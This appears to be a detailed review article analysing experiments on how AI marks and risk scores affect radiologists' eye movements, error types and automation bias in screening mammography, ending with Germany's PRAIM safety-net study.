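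*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers's doctoral thesis (2026), describes the experiment in full. The radiologists had between 4 and 32 years of screening experience and typically read about 11,000 examinations a year. They knew that cancer was more common among these examinations than in ordinary screening, but not that half of them contained it. They had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which made the task harder than usual. But the original screeners had caught 64 of the 75 cancers, so this was an easier set than the 40 missed cancers in the Nijmegen group's 2010 experiment.

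All the radiologists read the examinations without AI first, as part of an earlier study, and with AI at least 52 days later, so any benefit from having seen the images before would have made the AI look more helpful. But the radiologists never learned which women had cancer, and Gommers points out that experiments with a balanced order have found similar gains in accuracy. These points are less reassuring about the eye movements, because people may search a familiar image differently even if they don't consciously remember it.

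### More accurate, in different ways

The table shows the average results.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Coverage of the breast | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |

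The AUC rose clearly, but the changes in sensitivity and specificity were not statistically significant. One reason is that the radiologists' recall rates changed in different directions. One radiologist missed 2 more cancers with AI but raised 14 fewer false alarms, and that radiologist's AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Another found 11 more cancers and raised 12 more false alarms, with an AUC of 0.95 in both sessions. With AI, the second radiologist was more willing to recall women but no better at telling cancers from normal tissue.

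A radiologist who recalls more women will make fewer decision errors even if her judgement is no better. But specificity did not fall across the whole group, so a greater willingness to recall can't explain the overall improvement.

The net gain of 50 cancers also reflects changes in both directions. According to Gommers, the radiologists made the same recall decision in both sessions for 782 of the 900 cancer readings (12 radiologists reading 75 cancers each) and changed it for the other 118. For the total to rise by 50, they must have changed from a miss to a recall in 84 readings when using AI, and from a recall to a miss in 34. Some of these changes would probably have happened without AI, since radiologists don't always make the same decision twice, but measuring how many would have required a second unaided session.

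### The three error types

Gommers and colleagues counted a lesion as fixated if the radiologist looked at it or anywhere within 3 degrees of its edge. They used a looking time of one second to separate recognition errors from decision errors. When a lesion was visible in both views of the breast, they classified the error using the view in which the radiologist had looked at the lesion longest.

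The researchers reported each error type as a percentage of all misses. Multiplying these percentages by the total number of misses gives the approximate counts in the table. The last column shows what the counts with AI would have been if all three types had fallen by the same proportion.

| Error type | Share of misses, without → with AI | p | Approximate number, without → with AI | If all types had fallen equally |
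|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 12.7% → 8.7% | 0.46 | 21 → 10 | 15 |
| Recognition | 30.1% → 20.5% | 0.16 | 50 → 24 | 35 |
| Decision | 57.2% → 70.8% | 0.10 | 94 → 81 | 66 |

None of the three shares changed significantly, but this doesn't show that AI had no effect on search errors. If AI had prevented 30% of the errors of every type, radiologists would have found 50 more cancers and the shares would have stayed the same. The p-values test whether the mix of errors changed, so the counts are more relevant to whether there were fewer errors of each type.

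The chain formula can also be applied to these counts if we assume that the radiologists fixated every cancer they recalled. On that assumption, the chance of fixating a cancer rose with AI from 0.977 to 0.989, the chance of recognising a fixated cancer from 0.943 to 0.973, and the chance of judging a recognised cancer suspicious from 0.887 to 0.906. By this calculation, about a fifth of the improvement came from fixation, nearly half from recognition and a third from judgement.

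Search errors were so rare that preventing them could not have helped much. Even if AI had eliminated all 21 and the radiologists had recalled every one of those women, sensitivity would have risen by only 2.3 percentage points, but it rose by 5.6. If that estimate is about right, more than half of the gain came from cancers that the radiologists had already looked at without AI.

### Why there were so few search errors

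Search errors made up 12.7% of the unaided misses, compared with 25% to 34% in most of the earlier mammography experiments. The radiologists may have searched more thoroughly, but the studies also defined search errors differently. Wolfe and colleagues generally counted a miss as a search error unless the reader had fixated within 1.5 degrees of the centre of the mass. The newer study allowed a margin of 3 degrees around the lesion, which is about 2.6 cm at a viewing distance of 50 cm, so the region for even a tiny lesion was more than 5 cm across on the screen. Its radiologists could also avoid a search error by fixating the region in either of two views, while the readers in the earlier experiment saw only one.

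Some of the misses that Gommers and colleagues classified as recognition errors may therefore have involved a radiologist looking at tissue near the cancer. They used the wide margin to allow for inaccuracy in the eye tracker and uncertainty about the lesion's size. They reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a margin of 4 degrees, but a narrower margin would have been a more useful check on whether they had undercounted search errors.

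The one-second boundary between recognition and decision errors is also a choice. *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026), which studied CT scans, separated search errors from decision errors at two seconds and had no recognition category. Under that rule, all recognition errors in the mammography experiment would count as search errors, as would any decision errors with less than two seconds of gaze. Search errors would then make up at least 43% of unaided misses. Gommers and colleagues tried boundaries from zero to two seconds between recognition and decision errors. Decision errors tended to make up a larger share of misses with AI, but the difference was never significant.

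### Too few misses to compare

Based on their sensitivity, radiologists missed an average of about 14 cancers each without AI and 10 with it. On average, fewer than two of these misses were search errors without AI, and fewer than one with it. These numbers are so small that a single glance could double an individual radiologist's search errors or reduce them to zero.

The 12 radiologists' 280 misses are weaker evidence than 280 independent misses would be, because several radiologists often missed the same cancer. Treating the misses as independent would give a p-value of about 0.02 for the rise in the share of decision errors. The researchers instead repeatedly resampled the radiologists and examinations, which accounts for this overlap, and obtained a p-value of 0.10.

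The published p-values allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The true change in the share of search errors could plausibly range from their complete disappearance to a rise of about 6 percentage points. For decision errors, the range is from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 30. The results are therefore consistent with AI preventing nearly all search errors, or preventing them no more effectively than it prevented other misses.

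A larger set of examinations would help only if it contained many more cancers that radiologists miss. Choosing difficult cancers would be the quickest way to get them, but it could change the result, because cancers that are hard to interpret would add mostly decision errors.

### Longer looks at the lesion

With AI, the radiologists looked at lesions for an average of one second longer. Ten of the 12 looked for longer, one for the same time and one for less. Gommers and colleagues suggest that AI helped radiologists both to detect suspicious areas and to recognise that these areas required recall. The longer viewing time fits better with improved recognition, because a radiologist who is already looking at a lesion can use the extra time to examine its edges or compare the two views.

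The radiologist may have spent part of the extra second reading the software's score, because the region included the space around the lesion, where the mark and score were displayed. The longer look therefore doesn't prove that she judged the lesion more carefully. Even if she did re-examine the tissue, the score may have changed her decision more than anything she saw there.

Longer looks also affect how a miss is classified. Suppose a radiologist looks at a faint mass for 800 ms without AI and doesn't report it. With AI, she sees a mark on the mass, looks at it for another second and still decides it is harmless. The outcome for the patient is the same, but the miss now counts as a decision error instead of a recognition error. If this happened often, recognition errors would fall and decision errors would rise even if AI prevented no misses.

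A mark can also turn a search error into a decision error by drawing the radiologist's attention to a cancer that she then dismisses. The small fall in decision errors, from 94 to 81, may therefore understate how many of the original ones AI corrected. The totals alone don't identify which types of error the 84 corrected misses had been. Researchers would need to record the error type of each of the 165 unaided misses and its outcome in the second session.

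One of the thesis's examples shows how a mark can help some radiologists but not others. A 67-year-old woman had a cancerous mass in the upper outer part of her right breast, and the AI put the examination in its highest risk category. Four of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI. With AI, those four and five others recalled her. The remaining three did not, despite the risk category.

### Why the first look came no earlier

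Radiologists did not look at cancers sooner with AI, though they might be expected to if the marks guide their eyes. They took 3.8 seconds with AI and 3.4 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the researchers' explanation that radiologists probably began with their usual search and turned on the marks later.

On average, radiologists first looked at a lesion within four seconds of opening an examination, which took about 30 seconds to read. In most cases, they had probably looked at the cancer before pressing the button to show the AI marks. Hidden marks cannot speed up a first look, so we can learn little from this result about the effect of visible marks. Gommers has since tested a display in which the marks appear as soon as the examination opens.

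The average also does not rule out a benefit for search errors, because preventing them can raise the average and make radiologists look slower. A cancer that the radiologist never looks at has no time to first fixation, so it is left out of the average. If a mark later leads her to it, the average includes its long time to first fixation. In an invented example, marks prevent 11 search errors, and the radiologists first look at each of those cancers after 20 seconds. If nothing else changes, the average time to first fixation rises from 3.4 to 3.6 seconds.

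A better test would focus on the cancers a radiologist had not fixated before she turned on the marks, and count how many she then looked at and recalled. There may have been very few such cancers.

### Less of the breast covered

Radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast with AI and 11.1% without it, and 10 of the 12 radiologists covered less with AI. Both percentages are far lower than those for the students in the phantom experiment. Gommers and colleagues think this is because the radiologists viewed all four images on a large mammography monitor, so each fixation took in a smaller share of the breast.

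Low coverage did not lead to many search errors. Without AI, the radiologists covered about a ninth of the breast but fixated within the lesion region for roughly 98% of the cancers. This is partly because the regions were generously sized, but the radiologists must also have used peripheral vision and experience to choose where to look.

Coverage may have fallen with AI partly because radiologists finished some examinations sooner. Average reading time fell from 25.1 to 20.1 seconds when the AI rated an examination low risk, and rose from 36.7 to 47.2 seconds when it rated one medium-high. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured radiologists, while high scores prompted a second look. The coverage figures average all 150 examinations, so they combine shorter searches of normal breasts with any neglect of unmarked tissue in breasts that had a mark.

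In the AI session, radiologists covered 7.5% of the breast before turning on the marks and 4.7% afterwards (p < 0.001). The researchers think the radiologists searched as usual, then shifted their attention to the marked regions. This is plausible, but a radiologist who has just searched the breast would probably look at less of it the second time even without marks.

The 7.5% is also well below the 11.1% for a complete unaided reading. Radiologists may have cut their search short because the marks were only a click away, as the non-experts in the experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues seemed to do. The risk category, which was on the screen from the start, may also have influenced them. But a complete unaided reading includes any second look the radiologist chooses to take, so the two figures don't cover the same stage of the reading. A fairer comparison would measure coverage over the same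 number of seconds after the examination opened.

The narrower search would be dangerous if it made radiologists miss more of the cancers that the AI does not flag. This set provides little evidence on that, because the AI rated none of its 75 cancers as low risk.

### The AI did better alone

On these examinations, the AI alone had an AUC of 0.99, while radiologists using it had an AUC of 0.97. The numbers in each risk category show how much information the radiologists did not use.

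| Risk category | Examinations with cancer | Examinations without cancer | Cancers missed per 100 readings, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 47 | – |
| Intermediate | 4 | 24 | 54 → 60 |
| Medium-high | 12 | 4 | 45 → 38 |
| Very high | 59 | 0 | 10 → 4 |

Recalling every woman in the top two categories would have caught 71 of the 75 cancers with only four false alarms, for a sensitivity and specificity of about 95%. The radiologists using AI had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. Of their 115 misses, 86 were on examinations in those two categories.

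The radiologists had therefore seen a warning about three quarters of the cancers they missed. Some may have overlooked the marked place or never turned on the marks, but only about 10 of the 115 misses were search errors. In most of the others, they looked at the region of the cancer for more than a second and did not recall the woman. With more prominent boxes, the radiologists would probably have caught few of these cancers. To catch them, they would have had to give the AI's score more weight.

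In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Wolfe writes that "the readers could have had more faith in this AI in this situation". The qualifier "in this situation" matters because every examination in the top category contained cancer, which the radiologists could not have known. They had practised with the software on only 10 to 20 examinations and received no feedback during the experiment. More faith would also do harm when the AI is wrong.

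The rule would be less impressive in a screening programme. It gave four false alarms among 75 women without cancer, or about 53 per 1,000, while the Dutch programme recalls only 23 of every 1,000 women it screens. The radiologists also recalled women more readily than usual, including 11% of those without cancer in the unaided session, partly because they had no earlier mammograms to show whether a suspicious patch had changed. If they had applied their usual standard, they would probably have dismissed some of the cancers they recalled, and decision errors would have been more common.

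Low prevalence could also increase search errors by making radiologists stop searching sooner. In Hall's account of the editorial, Wolfe calls the improvement in AUC "modest" and recommends testing the software at the prevalence found in real screening.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

A small experiment on chest X-rays had the opposite result for coverage. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 images, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The radiologists saw boxes from the start in one session and no boxes in the other. The boxes were simulated, but the researchers told the radiologists that an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity had drawn them.

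The main analysis covered only lesions with a correct box. With boxes, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also read for 4.9 seconds longer and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, so they seem to have found the boxed lesion quickly and then continued to search. Their earlier arrival at the lesion supports the idea that the hidden marks in the mammography experiment came too late to affect the first look.

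Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect of AI on visual search may depend on the type of scan and the task. The order of the sessions is another possible explanation. Their radiologists read with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, while the mammography radiologists read without AI first. In both experiments, coverage was lower in the second session. Radiologists may search less the second time because they have seen the images before or have become used to the task.

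If so, the lower coverage in the mammography experiment may have had little to do with AI. The same explanation does not explain why radiologists looked at lesions longer with AI, because they did so in both experiments, and the AI session came first in one and second in the other.

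## What happens when the AI is wrong

In laboratory experiments, students often missed unmarked targets that they would probably have found without software. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals do the same with real mammograms. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read the same examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

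Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or its lack of one, despite visible evidence to the contrary. For example, a radiologist might dismiss a mass she can see because the AI didn't mark it, or call back a healthy woman for more tests because the AI marked harmless tissue.

### Ten readers and 14 missed cancers

The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 examinations without AI while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial system from Lunit. The system scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more.

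The researchers chose examinations on which the AI was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and had marked 14 of the 20 examinations without cancer.

Without AI, the median reader found 71% of the missed cancers, or 10 of 14, so most of them were visible to an experienced reader. With AI, the median fell to between five and six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall. If the researchers used the exact form of their test on the ten readers' scores, a p-value that low means that all ten did worse with AI.

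On the 14 marked examinations of healthy women, median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI (p = 0.004). The typical reader recalled 11 of these women unaided and eight or nine with AI. If the readers had followed the marks, they would have recalled more of the women.

Low scores may help radiologists dismiss false AI marks. In an example AuntMinnie published, the AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The researchers classified this examination as a false positive, but a reader could reasonably interpret such low scores as a sign that the tissue was harmless. A false mark with a score of 90 might be much harder to dismiss.

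The readers' experience may also have protected them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

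### Whether the readers looked at the missed cancers

On the examinations with missed cancers, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it (p = 0.03). Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). If they are right, the extra misses were mainly search errors.

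The readers' fixations also became slightly shorter on the healthy examinations that the AI wrongly marked, from an average of 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, according to the researchers' abstract. AuntMinnie reports this change for the missed cancers instead, but the researchers' comments in Hall's article about a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks confirm the abstract's version.

The distinction affects how strong the evidence for a shorter search is. On the examinations with cancer, readers' fixation rate fell by about 6%, while their sensitivity fell by 45% in relative terms. The drop in viewing time does not apply to those examinations, although Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too*, writes that readers looked at them less often and for less time, and concludes that "the visual search itself contracted".

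Over a 25-second reading, the two rates amount to 11.8 and 11.0 fixations. Both are surprisingly low, since people normally make three or four saccades a second. The researchers probably counted only some fixations, perhaps the longer ones, so a brief glance at a cancer might not have counted.

An average fixation rate for the whole examination also doesn't show which area the reader stopped looking at. Suppose a reader makes 12 fixations without AI, one of them on the cancer, and 11 with AI. Her fixation rate with AI is the same whether she skips the cancer or a patch of normal tissue. If she skips the cancer, she makes a search error. If she skips normal tissue, she still looks at the cancer, so any miss is a recognition or decision error.

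The size of the fall in sensitivity makes it unlikely that search errors explain all of the extra misses. The radiologists tested by Gommers and colleagues fixated about 98% of cancers unaided. If Taib's readers had done the same, and their chance of reporting a fixated cancer had not changed, they could have fixated only 54% of these cancers with AI:

0.98 × (39 / 71) = 0.54

The readers would have had to skip nearly half of the cancers while making only 6% fewer fixations per second. This could happen if the missing marks affected where they looked, but it seems more likely that they looked at many of the cancers and either didn't recognise them or judged them harmless. To find out, researchers would need to measure how long each reader looked at each missed cancer.

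If many of the extra misses were decision errors, hiding the marks until the reader clicks might not prevent them, because a reader who clicks and sees no mark can also be reassured.

### A general shift towards recalling less

With AI, readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the AI had missed and fewer of the healthy women it had wrongly marked. The readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the AI's errors had no particular effect.

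A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much this could explain. Suppose a reader recalls a woman whenever the suspicion raised by her scan exceeds a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the fall in recalls of healthy women from 79% to 61% corresponds to raising the threshold by about 0.52 standard deviations. The same change would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 52%. A general shift would therefore account for around 19 points of the 32-point fall in sensitivity, and something specific to the missed cancers would account for the other 13.

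This division is rough. The marks may have encouraged readers to recall some of the healthy women, in which case the general shift was larger than the model's estimate. If the low scores reassured readers instead, the shift was smaller. Sensitivity on the 26 correctly marked cancers would be a useful check, because readers who had become less willing to recall anyone should also have recalled fewer of those, unless the marks offset this.

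*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports a similar shift among radiologists who read another set of scans with an unusually high share of cancers. AI support lowered their sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%. Without AI, they had found more cancers and raised more false alarms than the original screeners did in practice, so AI may have moved them back towards their usual standard. Taib's readers also had plenty of room to become stricter, because they had recalled 11 of 14 healthy women without AI.

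The order of the rounds may also be a cause, since everyone read without AI first. But Gommers and colleagues used the same order, and their radiologists found more cancers in the second round, with AI.

According to Hall, the readers' fixations changed only when the AI was wrong, whereas a general loss of interest in the second round should have affected the other examinations too. But only six of those were healthy examinations without marks, and on the 26 correctly marked cancers, the marks may have attracted extra looks that hid a decline elsewhere. Having half of the readers start with AI would have been a better way to rule out an order effect.

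### Wrong advice about the category

Other experiments tested the effect of wrong assessments rather than missing marks. Imaging Technology News (2023) describes one by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

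*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the other two groups, but still gave the wrong category more than half the time.

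The two columns cover different mammograms, so some of the gap could come from differences in how hard they were to read. A radiologist can also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer. If the correct category is "suspicious" and the radiologist chooses "highly suggestive of cancer," the rating is wrong, but the woman needs a biopsy either way.

*AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, from AuntMinnieEurope, describes a Milan experiment that gives clearer evidence that wrong advice can change a radiologist's judgement. Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, half of them with cancer, and secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. For half of these altered readings, the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. For the other half, they made their own assessment first and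 could then change it.

When radiologists saw the AI's wrong recommendation before making their own assessment, they chose the same wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36%). Some of these errors may not be due to automation bias, because a radiologist could have chosen that category without the AI. When radiologists saw the recommendation after making their own assessment, they changed a correct assessment to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings (34%). A failure to search can't explain these errors, because the radiologists had already assessed the images correctly.

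The second result also weakens the case for Pesapane's advice that residents form an opinion before opening the AI output. In his own experiment, radiologists who did this were misled almost as often as those who saw the recommendation first. An early opinion does at least leave a record that a department can use to study disagreements with the AI.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons residents gave for changing their assessments. Those who changed a category gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, others said they trusted the AI more than their own judgement, and the rest gave another reason or an unclear one. When residents changed only their confidence level, the main reason was trust in the AI. These explanations may be incomplete, because people don't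 always notice how much a suggestion has influenced them.

### Showing where the AI found something

In the Milan experiment's third phase, the AI's recommendation came with a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image contributed most to its output. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 18% of readings when they saw it before making their own assessment, and changed a correct assessment in 17% when they saw it afterwards. Both rates were about half of those without heatmaps. Automation bias fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

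But the researchers had changed the AI's recommendation and probably left the analysis behind the heatmap unchanged. If so, a radiologist might have seen a recommendation for further investigation beside a heatmap that highlighted nothing convincing, which would have helped her notice the error. When a real AI system makes a mistake, the same faulty analysis produces both the recommendation and the heatmap, so they may agree. The heatmap phase also came last, after the radiologists had gained practice with the AI.

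Explanations helped less in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which deliberately used biased AI models. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were 61.7% accurate with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% accurate with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dratsch's interface could also display a heatmap, and the radiologists still made many errors, but he did not compare their results with and without it.

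Researchers in Rhode Island tested boxes on chest X-rays. Radiologists read 90 images, half showing lung cancer, first without AI and then in three sessions with invented AI results. These results labelled four cancers "normal" and eight healthy images "abnormal". In two of the sessions, radiologists saw only the labels. In the last, a box also outlined the suspicious region on every image labelled "abnormal".

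The analysis included results from five radiologists. Without AI, they missed an estimated 2.7% of the four wrongly labelled cancers. With labels alone, they missed 33.0% when they believed that the AI results would stay in the patient's file. Adding boxes reduced this to 20.7%, a significant improvement (p = 0.04). As in Patterson and Kunar's experiment with text messages, advice that didn't point to any part of the image misled people.

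The benefit of the boxes is harder to explain. The four cancers had no boxes in any session, because the AI had supposedly labelled those images normal. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved radiologists effort, which helped them search the images labelled normal. But the box session always came last, when radiologists had already seen each image three times, so familiarity may also have helped. The improvement also amounts to only two or three fewer misses in 20 readings (four cancers, each read by five radiologists).

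For the eight healthy images wrongly labeled "abnormal", the false alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to 86.0% with labels and 80.5% with labels and boxes. The difference between the two displays could have been due to chance. Taib's readers, by contrast, were less likely to raise a false alarm when the AI was wrong. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that the word "abnormal" is a stronger suggestion than a mark with a score of 35.

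AI software could warn radiologists when its output is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system that sorts examinations by whether the AI result is reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain, with radiologists judging the uncertain ones for themselves. In a test presented in December 2026, mean sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the new system, though the article also gives the last figure as 93%.

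The warnings are promising for cancers that would otherwise get a falsely reassuring score. But specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the conditions, so readers may have found more cancers partly by recalling more women. The warnings also depend on the software correctly identifying which of its results are unreliable. If it classifies a cancer as negative with high confidence, the radiologist has even more reason to dismiss the cancer.

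### How rare these errors are in screening

The AI was wrong much more often in these experiments than it would be in a screening programme. Taib and colleagues included errors on 28 of 60 examinations (47%). The AI was wrong about 30% of the time in the Dratsch and Milan experiments, and 13% of the time in the chest X-ray experiment. When a study has few readers, researchers need many AI errors to measure the effect of those errors.

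Cancers that the AI missed were especially common in Taib's set, making up 14 of the 60 examinations, or 233 per 1,000. England's rate is 9 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, an AI system that missed one cancer in 10 would miss 0.9 per 1,000 examinations, less than 1/200 of the rate in Taib's set.

False marks are a more common problem. In an evaluation of commercial AI on more than 30,000 screening examinations, the AI's negative results were about as reliable as those from radiologists, but it would have recalled more women (Imaging Technology News, 2025).

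Taib and colleagues recommend that software companies prioritize preventing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also advise against adding more marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict, because a given AI system can catch more cancers only by showing more marks. Readers in the experiment also often failed to dismiss false marks, recalling about 60% of the healthy women whose scans the AI had wrongly marked.

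The harm from missed cancers also has to be set against the benefit of correct marks. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 900 of whom have cancer, and the AI marks 810 of the cancers. At the rates Taib and colleagues found, readers would report 64 of the other 90 without AI and 35 with it, a loss of 29. If m is the share of cancers the AI marks, the gain in sensitivity on marked cancers needed to make up for the loss is

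32 × (1 − m) / m percentage points

If the AI marks 90% of the cancers, the gain has to be about 3.6 points. In the experiment, where the AI marked only 65%, it would have to be about 17 points.

The 32-point loss may differ in practice. Taib's readers had little experience with AI, and a radiologist who has used a good system for years may trust it more. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser warns that experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine worsens its performance. A radiologist who reads 11,000 examinations a year would see only about 10 cancers that the AI had missed, too few to reveal a small decline. Clauser therefore recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of examinations that represents its own patients.

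## When marks should appear and what screening programmes show

In the Milan experiment, wrong advice misled radiologists about as often when it came after their own assessment as when it came before. US regulators had expected the order to matter, so they required an unaided reading before older CAD systems showed their marks. In theory, the radiologist first searches the whole breast without marks to distract her, and the marks then show her places she skipped.

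Large studies of everyday practice found little benefit. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 US facilities, seven of which began using CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the detection rate rose only slightly, from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth.

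Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 in both groups. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with CAD.

Neither study tracked where radiologists looked, so the reason for the failure is uncertain. Radiologists may have dismissed correct marks along with the many false ones. They may also have searched less carefully the first time because they knew marks were coming, as the non-experts tested by Du-Crow and colleagues did. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* suggests that radiologists' experience of older CAD may still affect their attitudes to AI.

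### What each moment should do

Software can show its marks when the case opens, after the radiologist has judged the case alone, or when the radiologist asks for them. A request may reveal the result for one place or for the whole examination, and these are different designs. The table shows the effects each design should have if the arguments for and against marks are right.

| When marks appear | Search errors | Decision errors | Unmarked cancers |
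|---|---|---|---|
| As the case opens | Fewer at marked places | Marks and scores can inform her judgement, but she has no opinion of her own to compare them with | Most at risk, because marks compete for her attention from the start |
| After her own assessment | Fewer, if she checks every mark | Fewer, if she is willing to change her mind | Safer, if she searches as though no marks were coming |
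| On request, one place at a time | No direct effect | Fewer where she already has doubts | Safer during the search, but an empty response may reassure her |
| On request, all marks at once | Fewer, once she presses the button | Similar to marks after her own assessment | Depends on how much she searches before pressing the button |

Showing marks after the first reading also takes longer, because the radiologist has to return to an image she has already read. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* notes that in several studies of chest CT, reading was faster with marks available from the start than with marks shown afterwards, but performance was slightly poorer.

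### Marks at once or behind a button

A second experiment in the thesis by Gommers compared two of these designs using current AI. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read the same 150 examinations three times: without AI, with marks that appeared when they pressed a button, and with marks visible from the start. The researchers randomised the order of the sessions, which avoided the main weakness of the earlier eye-tracking experiment in Nijmegen.

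They also deliberately included many examinations that the AI got wrong. The AI was wrong if it gave a woman with cancer a score below 43 out of 100, the threshold for showing a mark, or gave a woman without cancer a score of 43 or above.

| Measure | Without AI | Marks behind a button | Marks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all 150 examinations | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| AUC, AI right (102 examinations) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
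| AUC, AI wrong (48 examinations) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI scored 43 or above | 79.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI scored below 43 | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |

Radiologists did better with AI when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and the timing of the marks made almost no difference to the AUC (p = 0.89 across all examinations). An AUC below 0.5 means that radiologists tended to rate healthy women's examinations as more suspicious than those of women with cancer. This happened even without AI, because the researchers had selected cancers that the software rated as harmless and normal tissue that it rated as suspicious, and the same images often misled radiologists.

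The last row seems to favour the button. The percentages imply only nine of these cancers, so nine radiologists made 81 readings of them. They recalled the woman in 22 readings without AI, 16 with the button and 10 with marks from the start. The difference between the button and marks from the start could be due to chance (p = 0.058; the researchers required a value below about 0.017).

Even if the difference is real, marks elsewhere in the breast probably didn't cause it, because an examination that scores below 43 has no marks. In both AI sessions, radiologists saw the risk category, which was "low" for these women, as soon as they opened the case, and pressing the button would have shown them nothing more. Habits from the other examinations could explain the difference, for example if radiologists got used to finishing a search before pressing the button.

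The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the category were hidden too, and Gommers calls for research on this. All nine radiologists wanted AI support. Seven preferred to ask for the marks, and three of them would also have preferred to ask for the category. The researchers recorded eye movements but have not yet analysed them, so they can't say whether the two displays led to different kinds of error.

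The result also doesn't contradict Hupse and colleagues, who found a benefit only when marks appeared on request, because their older system showed one location at a time, while this button showed all the marks at once.

### Germany's safety net

Software can also show its result only after the radiologist has made a decision, and only if the two conflict. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) evaluated such a system in the PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

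The software, from the German company Vara, tagged more than half of the examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had what the researchers call a safety net for a small group of examinations it rated highly suspicious. It did not reveal these at first, but if a radiologist called one normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious place marked, and she had to either change her assessment or reject the alert.

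The table follows the safety net through the 260,739 examinations in which at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown after a radiologist called the case normal | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
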